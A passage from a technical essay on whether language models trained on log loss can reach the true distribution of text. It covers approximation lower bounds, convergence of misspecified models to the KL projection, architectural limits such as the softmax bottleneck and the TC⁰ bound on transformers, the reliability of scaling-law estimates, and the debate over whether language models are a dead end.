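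The theorem requires the continuity condition, but Yarotsky notes that the best weights for a network do not always vary continuously with the target. He therefore proves a bound for ReLU networks without that condition. His proof uses a grid of N^d points and targets that have a small bump at some of the points and none at the others. Because the derivatives are limited, the bumps can be only about N^(−r) high. Each pattern of bumps is a different target, so a network that can approximate every target to within a third of a bump's height must be able to reproduce every pattern. But a ReLU network with W weights can produce all possible on-off patterns on at most about W² points, so W must be at least about N^(d/2). With ε proportional to the bumps' height, this gives W ≥ c·ε^(−d/(2r)), or about 10²⁵ in the example above.

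Parameter counts can also be misleading, because a single real number can store unlimited information in its digits. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give the example θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With only three parameters, this formula can approximate every continuous function on [0,1] as closely as desired. Nobody could train such a model in practice. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains why for a similar one-parameter family, where a tiny change in the parameter changes the output too much for fitting to be possible.

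Mao and Xu therefore count the bits needed to describe every function of smoothness r with a typical error of ε. Any method needs about ε^(−d/r) bits. The exponent is the same as in the 1989 theorem, and their result doesn't need the continuity condition.

### Whether real targets escape the worst case

These bounds apply to the hardest function in a very large class. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) points out that the 1989 theorem doesn't rule out that most functions of practical interest avoid the curse. A popular reply is that these functions do avoid it because real targets are compositional, meaning they consist of simple steps that each use only a few inputs.

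A function of 100 variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using 99 two-variable functions in all. If each of these has slopes of at most 1, their errors at worst add up, so a final error of 0.1 allows each one an error of about 0.001. With r = 2, and ignoring constants, that takes on the order of 1,000 parameters per function, or about 100,000 in total. An arbitrary smooth function of 100 variables would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ parameters.

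Composition can save neurons even in one dimension. Yarotsky approximates x² using a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Repeatedly feeding the function's output back into it produces sawtooth curves with 2, 4, 8 and more teeth. A weighted sum of x and the first ten curves reproduces x² with an error of about 0.0000002, using a few dozen neurons in a deep network. A network with one hidden layer needs several hundred for the same accuracy. The saving extends to discrete computation, since a network can reproduce any circuit of logic gates with a number of neurons that grows only polynomially with the number of gates.

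The reply shows that structure of this kind would be enough. It is harder to show that images and text have it, because the main evidence is that networks of practical size work well on them, and other kinds of structure could also explain that. Mao and Xu attribute the dimension-independent rates proved for shallow networks to the target classes, which take few bits to describe, and not to the networks. *Dimension independent bounds for general shallow networks* (2019) likewise avoids the curse of dimensionality either by assuming a different class of target or by dropping the requirement that parameters vary continuously with the target. Even if a small network could represent the target, training might not find that network in feasible time.

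None of this refutes the limit claim, because that claim allows unlimited neurons, so premise 3 holds for continuous targets on a bounded domain. A practical conclusion also needs the favourable structure. Any trained network is finite, so it matters what a misspecified model learns from unlimited data.

### Where infinite data lead a misspecified model

Minimizing empirical log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the estimates can converge even when the model doesn't contain the true distribution. Halbert White gave simpler conditions for convergence in 1982 and interpreted the limit as the KL projection of the true distribution onto the model class, meaning the member of the class closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

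A model with parameters θ has distribution q_θ. The population loss and KL(p‖q_θ) differ only by the fixed entropy of p, so they have the same minimiser, θ*. Suppose that for every neighbourhood of θ* there is a δ > 0 such that the population loss outside the neighbourhood is higher than at θ* by at least δ. Once there are enough data for the empirical and population losses to differ by less than δ/2 at every θ, the minimiser of the empirical loss must lie inside the neighbourhood. This holds for every neighbourhood, however small, so the minimiser of the empirical loss converges to θ*.

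Besides the conditions for premise 2, the argument requires a finite expected loss and a single best θ. If the set of parameters is bounded and the loss varies continuously with them, without extreme values, the empirical loss gets close to the expected loss at every θ simultaneously. If several values of θ tie for the lowest loss, the estimate may keep jumping among them. The argument also depends on premise 4, that training finds the global minimum of the empirical loss.

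KL(p‖q_θ*) need not be small. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data generally cannot correct misspecification, whereas the effect of a badly chosen prior fades as the sample grows. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that θ* may also have no meaningful interpretation.

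### One Gaussian fitted to two clusters

Suppose that half the data come from N(−3, 1), a Gaussian with mean −3 and variance 1, and half from N(3, 1). The model is a single Gaussian with adjustable mean m and variance v. Its population loss is

L(m, v) = ½ ln(2πv) + E[(x − m)²] / (2v)

For any v, the best m is the true mean, 0. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero then gives the true variance, 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 9 from the distance between the clusters and the overall mean. The limit is therefore N(0, 10).

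The loss at this limit is 2.57 nats and the entropy of the true distribution is about 2.11, so the KL divergence is about 0.46 nats. The fitted density is highest at 0, where it is about 28 times the true density. The model assigns 25 per cent of its probability to values between −1 and 1, although only 2.3 per cent of the data fall there. It does get the mean and variance right, so it would work well if only those were needed.

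More data only make this answer more certain. The standard error of the mean falls from about 0.3 after 100 observations to 0.003 after a million, while the KL divergence stays at 0.46 nats. The usual formula for a Gaussian model also misstates the uncertainty. With a million observations, it gives the estimated variance a standard error of 0.014, but the real figure is 0.006 because these data have lighter tails than a Gaussian. The correct formula for a misspecified model, known as the sandwich covariance, uses both the curvature of the loss and the variability of its gradient. When the model is correctly specified, the two are equal and the formula reduces to the usual one. Jewson explains that Bayesian methods have the same problem because their intervals follow the usual formula.

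The KL projection is also sensitive to rare observations, because log loss grows without bound as the predicted probability approaches zero. If a faulty instrument recorded one value in every thousand as 100, the fitted variance would double to about 20. Jewson reviews methods that replace the KL divergence with measures less sensitive to such values. Many of these methods converge to the same limit as maximum likelihood when the model is correctly specified, but to different members of the class when it is not.

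Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence changes which model fits best. KL(p‖q) averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to values that occur. KL(q‖p) averages over the model's samples, so it penalises a model that produces values the data rarely contain.

| Model | KL(p‖q), in nats | KL(q‖p), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |

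Minimising the reverse divergence gives a Gaussian that fits one cluster almost exactly, so its samples look realistic, but it leaves out the other cluster, which is half of the true distribution. Training on log loss minimises the forward divergence, which requires only samples from p. Computing the reverse divergence requires the value of p(x), which nobody knows for text or images.

### When a Bayesian learner doesn't settle

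Maximum likelihood selects one setting of the parameters, while a Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings. The learner starts from a prior, reweights each setting by the probability it assigned to the data, and averages the settings' predictions under the resulting posterior. Jewson reports that with regular models and enough data, the posterior concentrates around θ*, the same limit as maximum likelihood.

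In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen found a simple case where this fails. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was uniform between −1 and 1, and y was Gaussian noise with mean 0. On tails, both x and y were exactly 0. The learner averaged over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with noise of constant variance. The best predictor in this class is the constant y = 0, which is also the simplest, and the prior gave it substantial weight. After 100 observations the posterior mean was already overfitting. In their experiments with models of increasing complexity, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models as the sample grew, and these predicted y badly.

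The cause is the false assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, standard Bayesian inference worked very well. The learner predicts with a mixture of many polynomials, which may not belong to the model class. The plausible polynomials agree near x = 0, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture therefore has less spread at 0 than elsewhere, and matches the uneven noise better than any single polynomial can. The two-cluster data are a simpler example, because an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) is exactly the true distribution, although neither is close to it alone.

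So the learner can have a lower log loss than the best member of its class while making worse predictions of y in squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen accept standard Bayes for anyone who cares only about log loss. The mixture may even be closer to the truth than θ* is in KL divergence, the measure this argument uses. But enough data will not always bring a Bayesian learner to the KL projection. The theorems that guarantee this convergence require stronger conditions than those for correctly specified models. In a second experiment, with a single model of high but finite dimension, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best predictor, but only at a far larger sample size than a correct model would need.

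They fix this by raising the probability of the data to a power η, the learning rate (not the step size of gradient descent), before combining it with the prior. Setting η = 1 gives standard Bayes, and a smaller value makes the posterior respond more slowly to the data. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and selects the value with the lowest total loss. It averages the losses of individual parameter settings drawn from the posterior, so a mixture of settings that disagree doesn't score well just because their combined prediction is good. With the 100 polynomial data points, it selected an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

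Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applies a version of SafeBayes to statistical models of real networks and finds that the best η is below 1 for every network. This suggests that the standard posterior is overconfident on such data, but not that it would fail to recover with more data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a later result that, if η stays bounded, the learner's predictions converge to those of maximum likelihood as the data grow. Where that result applies, η affects how much data the learner needs, but the limit is still the KL projection. The result can't apply where the posterior keeps moving to more complex models, because then the predictions have no single limit.

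### Enlarging the class

The obvious response to misspecification is to use a larger class. In the two-cluster example, the class of equal mixtures of two Gaussians contains the true distribution, so the KL projection onto it is exact. A well-behaved, correctly specified model with k parameters has an expected KL divergence of roughly k/(2n) nats after n observations. Going from two parameters to four therefore adds only about 0.001 nats of estimation error at n = 1,000, while removing the misspecification error of 0.46 nats.

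Much larger classes can also be affordable. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, study a Bayesian learner whose class contains the true distribution. They prove that its average excess loss per observation is at most

ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of all settings whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε². The size of the class doesn't appear in the bound. If w is 2^(−1000), the second term is 0.01 bits per observation after 100,000 observations. Adding so many alternatives that w shrinks by a factor of a million costs only another 20 bits in total.

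Enlarging the class can greatly increase the data needed when the prior doesn't already favour the truth. Mao and Xu's bit count implies that, however a prior is spread over all functions of smoothness r, some target has a neighbourhood with a weight of only about 2^(−m), where m is around ε^(−d/r). For d = 100, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, the bound would not be useful for that target until n reached about 10⁵⁰. Enlarging the class therefore requires little extra data if the prior, or the architecture that plays its role, already favours distributions like the true one. Feder and colleagues argue that deep networks have such a preference for naturally occurring data. Their theorem assumes that the class contains the truth, and they only outline an extension to misspecified models.

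Computation is a separate problem, as the two-Gaussian model shows. If both components start with the same mean and variance, their gradients are identical at every step, so the components never separate. Gradient descent then converges to N(0, 10), the best answer in the smaller class, even with unlimited data and a model that contains the true distribution. On a finite sample, the larger class has no best fit, because centring one component on a single observation and shrinking its variance towards zero sends the empirical loss to minus infinity. Setting a minimum variance prevents this.

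A model class can also grow without limit and still be unable to represent the true distribution. A mixture of Gaussians that all have mean 0 has its highest density at 0, however many components it has, so it can't represent the two clusters. Jewson cautions that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed-size inputs avoid this problem because of the universal approximation theorem, but some transformers and recurrent networks have errors that extra width doesn't remove.

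## Architectures whose error more data and width cannot remove

An architecture is a dead end along some axis, such as width, data or training time, if its population loss stays at least a fixed amount above the entropy of the true distribution no matter how much we increase it along that axis. Increasing something else may still close the gap. For example, if a network is a dead end in width, its loss can still reach the entropy once it has enough layers.

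### A bit that repeats ten places later

Suppose a source emits a stream of bits. The first ten are fair coin flips. Each later bit repeats the bit ten places back with probability 0.9 and is its opposite with probability 0.1. A model that has learned the rule has an expected log loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats per later bit, which is the entropy.

If the model sees only the latest five bits, it has no information about the next one. The stream consists of ten independent sequences, interleaved. Positions 1, 11, 21 and so on form one sequence, positions 2, 12, 22 and so on form another, and the next bit belongs to a different sequence from all five visible bits. The best the model can do is give each value probability 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats per bit. This exceeds the entropy of the true distribution by 0.368 nats per bit. That excess is the KL divergence from the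 true distribution to its KL projection onto this class of models, and more data or width will not reduce it.

Windows of six to nine bits don't help either. At ten bits, the achievable loss drops from 0.693 to 0.325. A researcher who tried every window from one to nine bits would see the loss stay at 0.693 and could reasonably conclude that the source was a fair coin.

Depth can do the work of a wider window. Suppose each layer combines the current position with the four before it. One layer sees five bits, two see nine and three see thirteen, so the floor is still 0.693 with two layers and disappears with three. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, has no window at all and needs only ten bits of memory. (Training time can also be a dead axis, if units in the network stop learning, but in that case suitable parameters exist and training fails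 to find them.)

### A narrow output layer

Most language models condense the context into d numbers, h, and score each token x by the dot product of h with d learned numbers for that token, w_x. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a small d limits the model regardless of which network computes h.

For example, suppose there are three tokens and three equally common contexts. In each context, a different token has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. With d = 1, the score of a token is a single product w_x·h, so the token with the largest w scores highest when h is positive, and the token with the smallest w does when h is negative. The middle token can tie with the others but can never score highest alone, so the model gets at least one context wrong. The lowest loss it can reach is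 about 0.82 nats, while the entropy is 0.64 nats. With d = 2, the token vectors can be the corners of a triangle, and the model can match the probabilities in all three contexts exactly.

The general argument starts from a table A of the true log probabilities, with one row for each context and one column for each token. The rank of A is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. The model's table of scores is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax output, and such shifts change the table's rank by at most 1. If d is less than rank(A) − 1, the model gives some context the wrong distribution. Neither more data nor extra layers or neurons below h can correct this error.

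Increasing d helps, and d never has to exceed the size of the vocabulary. Widening a model usually increases d too, so the bottleneck is permanent only in designs that hold d fixed. Yang and colleagues proposed a less resource-intensive remedy: compute several softmax distributions and average them. The logarithm of an average isn't linear in the scores, so the rank limit no longer applies. (Averaging the vectors h before a single softmax would leave it in place.) On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, this change to a strong recurrent model lowered its perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The loss fell by about 0.05 nats per word.

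How much error the bottleneck causes on real text depends on the rank of A, which nobody can measure without the true distribution, so Yang and colleagues present the high rank of natural language as a hypothesis. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) confirms the rank limit but shows that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one, at almost any probability. For example, if the tokens are spaced around a circle, the token that h points towards is the most likely, and a longer h makes it more probable. But the next most likely tokens are always its neighbours on the circle. In principle, then, the bottleneck does not harm a model that always outputs its top token, but it does cause errors in one that has to match the whole distribution.

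Researchers have recently become more concerned with how the output layer affects training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this layer also compresses the gradient, because the corrections for every score in a large vocabulary must pass back through only d numbers. If so, widening h would help training even where the rank limit does no harm.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, processes all its input tokens in parallel. In its attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute when it has a fixed number of layers and uses about log n bits of precision for its internal numbers, where n is the length of the input.

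The proof compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such circuits can simulate the transformer. TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. It seems to exclude tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

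In the shell game, for example, five cups stand in a row, someone makes n swaps, and the player has to say where a particular cup ended up. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take two inputs and whose depth grows with log n. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the shell game for every n. *LED* (2026) states this limit for networks whose width may grow polynomially with n, so widening them at that rate doesn't remove it.

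Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the bound applies only as n grows. If nobody makes more than 20 swaps, there are at most 10²⁰ sequences of that length, and a network with enough neurons could store all the answers. That would satisfy premise 3, but the network would have to be absurdly large. The bound also concerns perfect answers, so on its own it doesn't prove that the average loss stays a fixed amount above the entropy.

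Adding layers removes the limit for the shell game. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one result is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. With this method, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of swaps.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, is another way around this limit. In the shell game, the model could write down the order of the cups after every swap, so each new line would require only the previous line and one swap. The problems a transformer can solve this way depend on the number of steps. According to *LED*, a number that grows only with log n leaves the transformer inside TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly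 the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports in its overview of the field that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

These results concern answering questions, which is a different task from matching the distribution of a text corpus. People often publish a result without the working, and in standard training the model must predict the first token of that result in one forward pass, without intermediate steps. A model that reasons privately before every token could do better, but the usual version of the argument doesn't assume such a model.

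A third option is to change the layers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer keeps a small matrix as its memory. Leaving out a decay factor, it multiplies this memory at each token by I − 2βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1, and then adds new information. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the multiplier is almost exactly

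[0 1]
[1 0]

which swaps two stored entries. Without the factor of 2, every number in this matrix would be ½. The layer would average the two entries and lose track of which was which.

Recurrent layers, by contrast, cannot recall an arbitrary item from a long enough list, because their memory has a fixed size. In Merrill and colleagues' configuration, with 32,000 tokens of context, a full attention layer stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 mebibyte. They prove that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve a task that neither type can solve alone, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The model must follow swaps among five pointers and then look up the bit that one of them points to. With 128 swaps and 128 bits, the two pure designs were right 54 and 64 per cent of the time, not far above guessing, and the hybrid was right every time. A hybrid without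 the factor of 2 was right 57 per cent of the time.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The hybrid doesn't refute this, because it can still solve only problems that parallel circuits solve quickly. But it shows that parallel training allows more computation than the transformer uses. An architecture that could express every polynomial-time task in one pass probably couldn't be trained in parallel over long texts, because complexity theorists expect some of those tasks to be inherently sequential.

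### A bounded amount of work per token

Hybrids and transformers are both autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) covers all such models that do at most a polynomial amount of computation per token, regardless of how their layers are designed.

Consider strings that consist of a logical formula followed by a list of true-or-false values that satisfy it. Suppose the formula is

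(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and that all satisfying lists are equally likely. Of the 16 possible lists, 11 satisfy the formula, and A₁ is true in 8 of them. The correct probability that the next token is "true" is therefore 8/11, or about 0.73. With four variables a model can count the cases, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ lists. Even deciding whether the probability of "true" is above zero means deciding whether the formula has a solution in which A₁ is true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Yet checking a finished string is easy, because it only requires substituting the values into the formula.

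Lin and colleagues used satisfiability to construct distributions that no efficient autoregressive model can match, even if its parameter count grows polynomially with string length. Such a model can't even assign positive probability to exactly the strings that can occur. Their proof assumes that satisfiability has no efficient solution, even with a polynomial amount of stored advice. The limit applies however the model obtains its parameters, so unlimited data and training don't remove it.

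Giving up one of the properties that make these models convenient does remove the error. If the number of parameters can grow faster than any polynomial, the model can store the answers. An energy-based model assigns a score to a whole string at once, so scoring takes little compute but sampling takes a lot. A latent-variable model generates hidden working and then the visible string, so sampling takes little compute. But computing the probability of a visible string takes a lot, because it means summing over all the hidden working that could have led to that string. A language model that samples private reasoning before it answers is a latent-variable model. Its training can't simply minimise the log loss of the answer, because nobody can compute that loss exactly.

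The same difficulty arises in ordinary text whenever a writer works something out first and then writes it down in an order that makes it harder to predict. Suppose someone picks two large primes, multiplies them, and writes the product followed by the primes. The product determines the primes, so an ideal model would predict them with certainty. A model that can't factor large numbers has to spread its probability over many candidates. If the writer had put the primes first, the model would only have had to multiply them to predict the product.

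*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) derives a lower bound on the loss from this difficulty. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptography depends on such functions, and multiplying primes is a standard candidate. Under this assumption, some distributions can be sampled efficiently, but every efficient autoregressive model's loss on them exceeds the entropy by at least a fixed amount per token, as in the ten-back example.

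A different efficient algorithm can still exploit the regularity that the predictor misses. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for the same distributions, an efficient compression scheme has an average compressed length exactly equal to the entropy. In the primes example, a compressor can read the whole string, store only the primes and recompute the product during decompression, whereas a next-token predictor must predict the product before it sees the primes. Compression loses this advantage if the codewords must preserve the alphabetical order of the texts. Mazor and colleagues show that such compressors are equivalent to autoregressive models, to within 2 bits per text.

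Filtering can also create this problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers an efficient autoregressive model whose outputs are kept only if they pass an efficient yes-or-no check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If P ≠ NP, then for some models and checks, no efficient autoregressive model can reproduce even the set of outputs that pass. A corpus filtered for correctness may therefore be harder to predict than the unfiltered one, although each document is still easy to check.

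These theorems show that the computation per token may have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, which conflicts with premise 5. None of them contradicts premise 3 if "unlimited capacity" includes unlimited computation per token.

### What training runs show

The theorems don't show how much any of these limits increases error on real text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, using the same training data and context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This would be expected of a model with a fixed-size memory, which gains little from context it can't hold. However, a wider LSTM has a larger memory, and the experiments covered only a limited range of sizes. They show that LSTMs make worse use of long contexts,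 but they don't prove that LSTMs have an error that more data and width can't remove.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compares ten architectures trained at a range of sizes and finds that the best one can change with scale. The ranking at one size is therefore poor evidence about the ranking in the limit.

Merrill and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. Their 7-billion-parameter hybrid closely follows Olmo 3, a transformer of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, except for its recurrent layers and small adjustments to keep the two comparable. It reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. These results show that the hybrid learns faster. To find out whether its loss also has a lower limit, Merrill and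 colleagues fitted curves to smaller models and extrapolated.

### What the constant in a scaling law measures

The usual curve, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five quantities come from fitting the curve to the losses of many trained models. As N and D grow, the last two terms vanish and only E, the irreducible loss, remains.

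Every model in the fit belongs to one family, so E includes both the entropy of the text and any excess loss that this family and its training never remove. Fitting the curve to five-bit models of the ten-back source would give an E of 0.693, of which 0.368 comes from the architecture. Comparing families can reveal part of the excess. If two families reached different limits on the same text, the entropy could be no higher than the lower limit, so the gap would be excess loss in the family with the higher limit.

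Estimates of E are too uncertain for this to work well yet. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 1.69 nats per token. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed part of the data from a figure in the original paper, refitted the curve and obtained 1.82. They also judged the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, still had about 0.25 nats per token of removable loss according to the original fit, but about 0.16 according to the refit.

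Merrill and colleagues fitted the curve separately to transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, once with all five quantities free and once with both exponents fixed at 0.22. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Family | E, exponents free | E, exponents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) |
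| Recurrent | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) | 1.61 (1.59 to 1.62) |

The order of the three families reverses between the columns. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's lower E in the free fit was probably an artefact. The narrow intervals on the right don't establish which order is correct, because they are valid only if 0.22 is the correct exponent for every family. With that exponent, halving either of the two removable terms takes about 23 times as many parameters or tokens. Even Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the largest model used to check the fits, had a loss of 2.02, far above every estimate in the table.

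The clearest difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer in the fixed-exponent fit. This is only a 12 per cent reduction, but because the exponent on D is so small, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reduce the data term to the same level. The measured advantage of the more expressive architecture is therefore that it learns faster. The fits don't show that the transformer has a higher floor.

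*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) treats the fitted constant, or floor, as a measure of an architecture's long-term potential. When it extrapolates computation, its hybrid has a floor of 0.58 and the transformer 0.64. When it extrapolates data, the transformer's floor is 1.82 and the hybrids' floors are nearly identical. The floor is hard to interpret as a property of either the text or the architecture, because the transformer's changes from 0.64 to 1.82 depending on which quantity is extrapolated.

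E also trades off against the other fitted quantities. *Complex KDA* (2026) fitted several recurrent and hybrid designs, then repeated the fit with a lower E from another study. The data exponent became smaller, so the curve descended more slowly towards a lower floor. Over the range of an experiment, two such curves can be nearly indistinguishable. Values of E from different projects also aren't directly comparable, because the loss per token depends on the text and how it is split into tokens.

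A smooth scaling curve doesn't rule out an error that more data and width can't remove, either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recovered the basic scaling-law results with transformers of only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, even though such a model can't use text before that window and any predictive information there raises its minimum loss. The exponents may not reveal this kind of error either. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models and that architecture mainly affects the coefficients. Merrill and colleagues likewise couldn't distinguish the exponents of their three families.

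### The dispute over whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and in September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that they are "not a viable path" to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made related criticisms of neural networks for decades. By contrast, Anthropic projects in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if current trends continue, AI systems could by 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. These claims are about capability, and most don't depend on whether a model can represent the true distribution.

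Producing text one token at a time does not in itself cause errors. If the next-token probabilities were exactly right, the generated texts would have exactly the true distribution. One of LeCun's arguments seems to be about what such models can represent, but it depends on assumptions about the errors they make. It assumes that each token has the same probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, independently of the others, and that the model never recovers. A text of n tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which is less than 1 per cent when e = 0.01 and n = 500. The arithmetic is correct, but a model that can notice and correct a mistake violates the assumption that it never recovers.

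The limits on representation in the theorems of Lin and colleagues and of Mazor and colleagues apply to every efficient next-token predictor, including a hand-written one with explicit rules, so they are no reason to prefer another kind of next-token predictor to a neural network. The TC⁰ bound is more specific to transformers, and reasoning steps and recurrent layers each relax it.

Marcus's main objection is that neural networks have no built-in mechanism for handling variables and rules, so they generalise unreliably to cases unlike their training data. He favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. Transformers with enough reasoning steps can represent any polynomial-time procedure, including one that applies rules to variables, so the remaining question is whether training finds such a procedure or a substitute that works only on familiar inputs. Both can have the same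 population loss, because inputs that never occur under the true distribution don't affect it.

LeCun's argument about data is that text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and acting, and that no amount of text will supply it. The argument would hold even if a model matched the distribution of text perfectly. His proposed alternative would change both the data and the objective. It would learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features of what happens next rather than every detail. Developers of language models have also changed the objective, by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The success of a model trained this way is weak evidence about what next-token prediction alone would have achieved.

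Results from 2026 count against the stronger predictions of a plateau. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for leading models when the benchmark was released in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the same organisation, reported that by September OpenAI's model had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The extra 37 points came from the system around the network, which theorems about a single pass through the network don't cover. Marcus still disputes that this model amounts to general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does.

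## Global convergence proofs for infinitely wide networks

Premise 4 requires training to reach the global minimum of the population loss. Benchmark scores can't show whether it does, and the best support for the premise comes from theorems about networks with infinitely wide layers. The loss is convex when the logits are linear in the parameters, and these theorems recover a form of that convexity for networks whose logits are not.

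### Convexity in the distribution of neurons

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, whose output is

h(x) = (1/m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

Here σ is the activation, and neuron j has input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The output is an average of m neurons' contributions, so it depends only on the distribution μ of (aⱼ, wⱼ) across neurons. If half the neurons come from one distribution and half from another, the network outputs the average of what each distribution would give alone, so the output is linear in μ. Squared loss and log loss are convex in the output, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. As Bach and Chizat (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, the loss is therefore convex in μ, although typically not in the weights.

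The model with logits aᵢ·bᵢ had two solutions with opposite signs, and the loss was higher halfway along the straight line between them. If we average the logits of many copies of that model, the average is correct even when some copies are at one solution and the rest are at the other. Changing the proportion of copies at each solution therefore moves the averaged model from one to the other without ever raising the loss.

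This convexity isn't enough to prove that gradient descent succeeds, because gradient descent can't directly change the proportions by removing neurons with some weights and creating neurons with others. It changes each neuron's weights slightly at each step, following the gradient. Training can therefore stop when no small change lowers the loss, even if adding a neuron with very different weights would.

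Suppose the input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the correct output is 1 in both cases, and each neuron computes a·max(0, wx). If every neuron starts with w > 0 and |a| < w, then w stays positive throughout training, because gradient flow keeps w² − a² constant for each neuron. Every neuron therefore outputs 0 at x = −1, and those examples produce no gradient. Training raises the network's output at x = 1 to 1, but the output at x = −1 stays at 0, so the mean squared error stops falling at 0.5. Adding more neurons, even infinitely many, doesn't help unless some start with w < 0.

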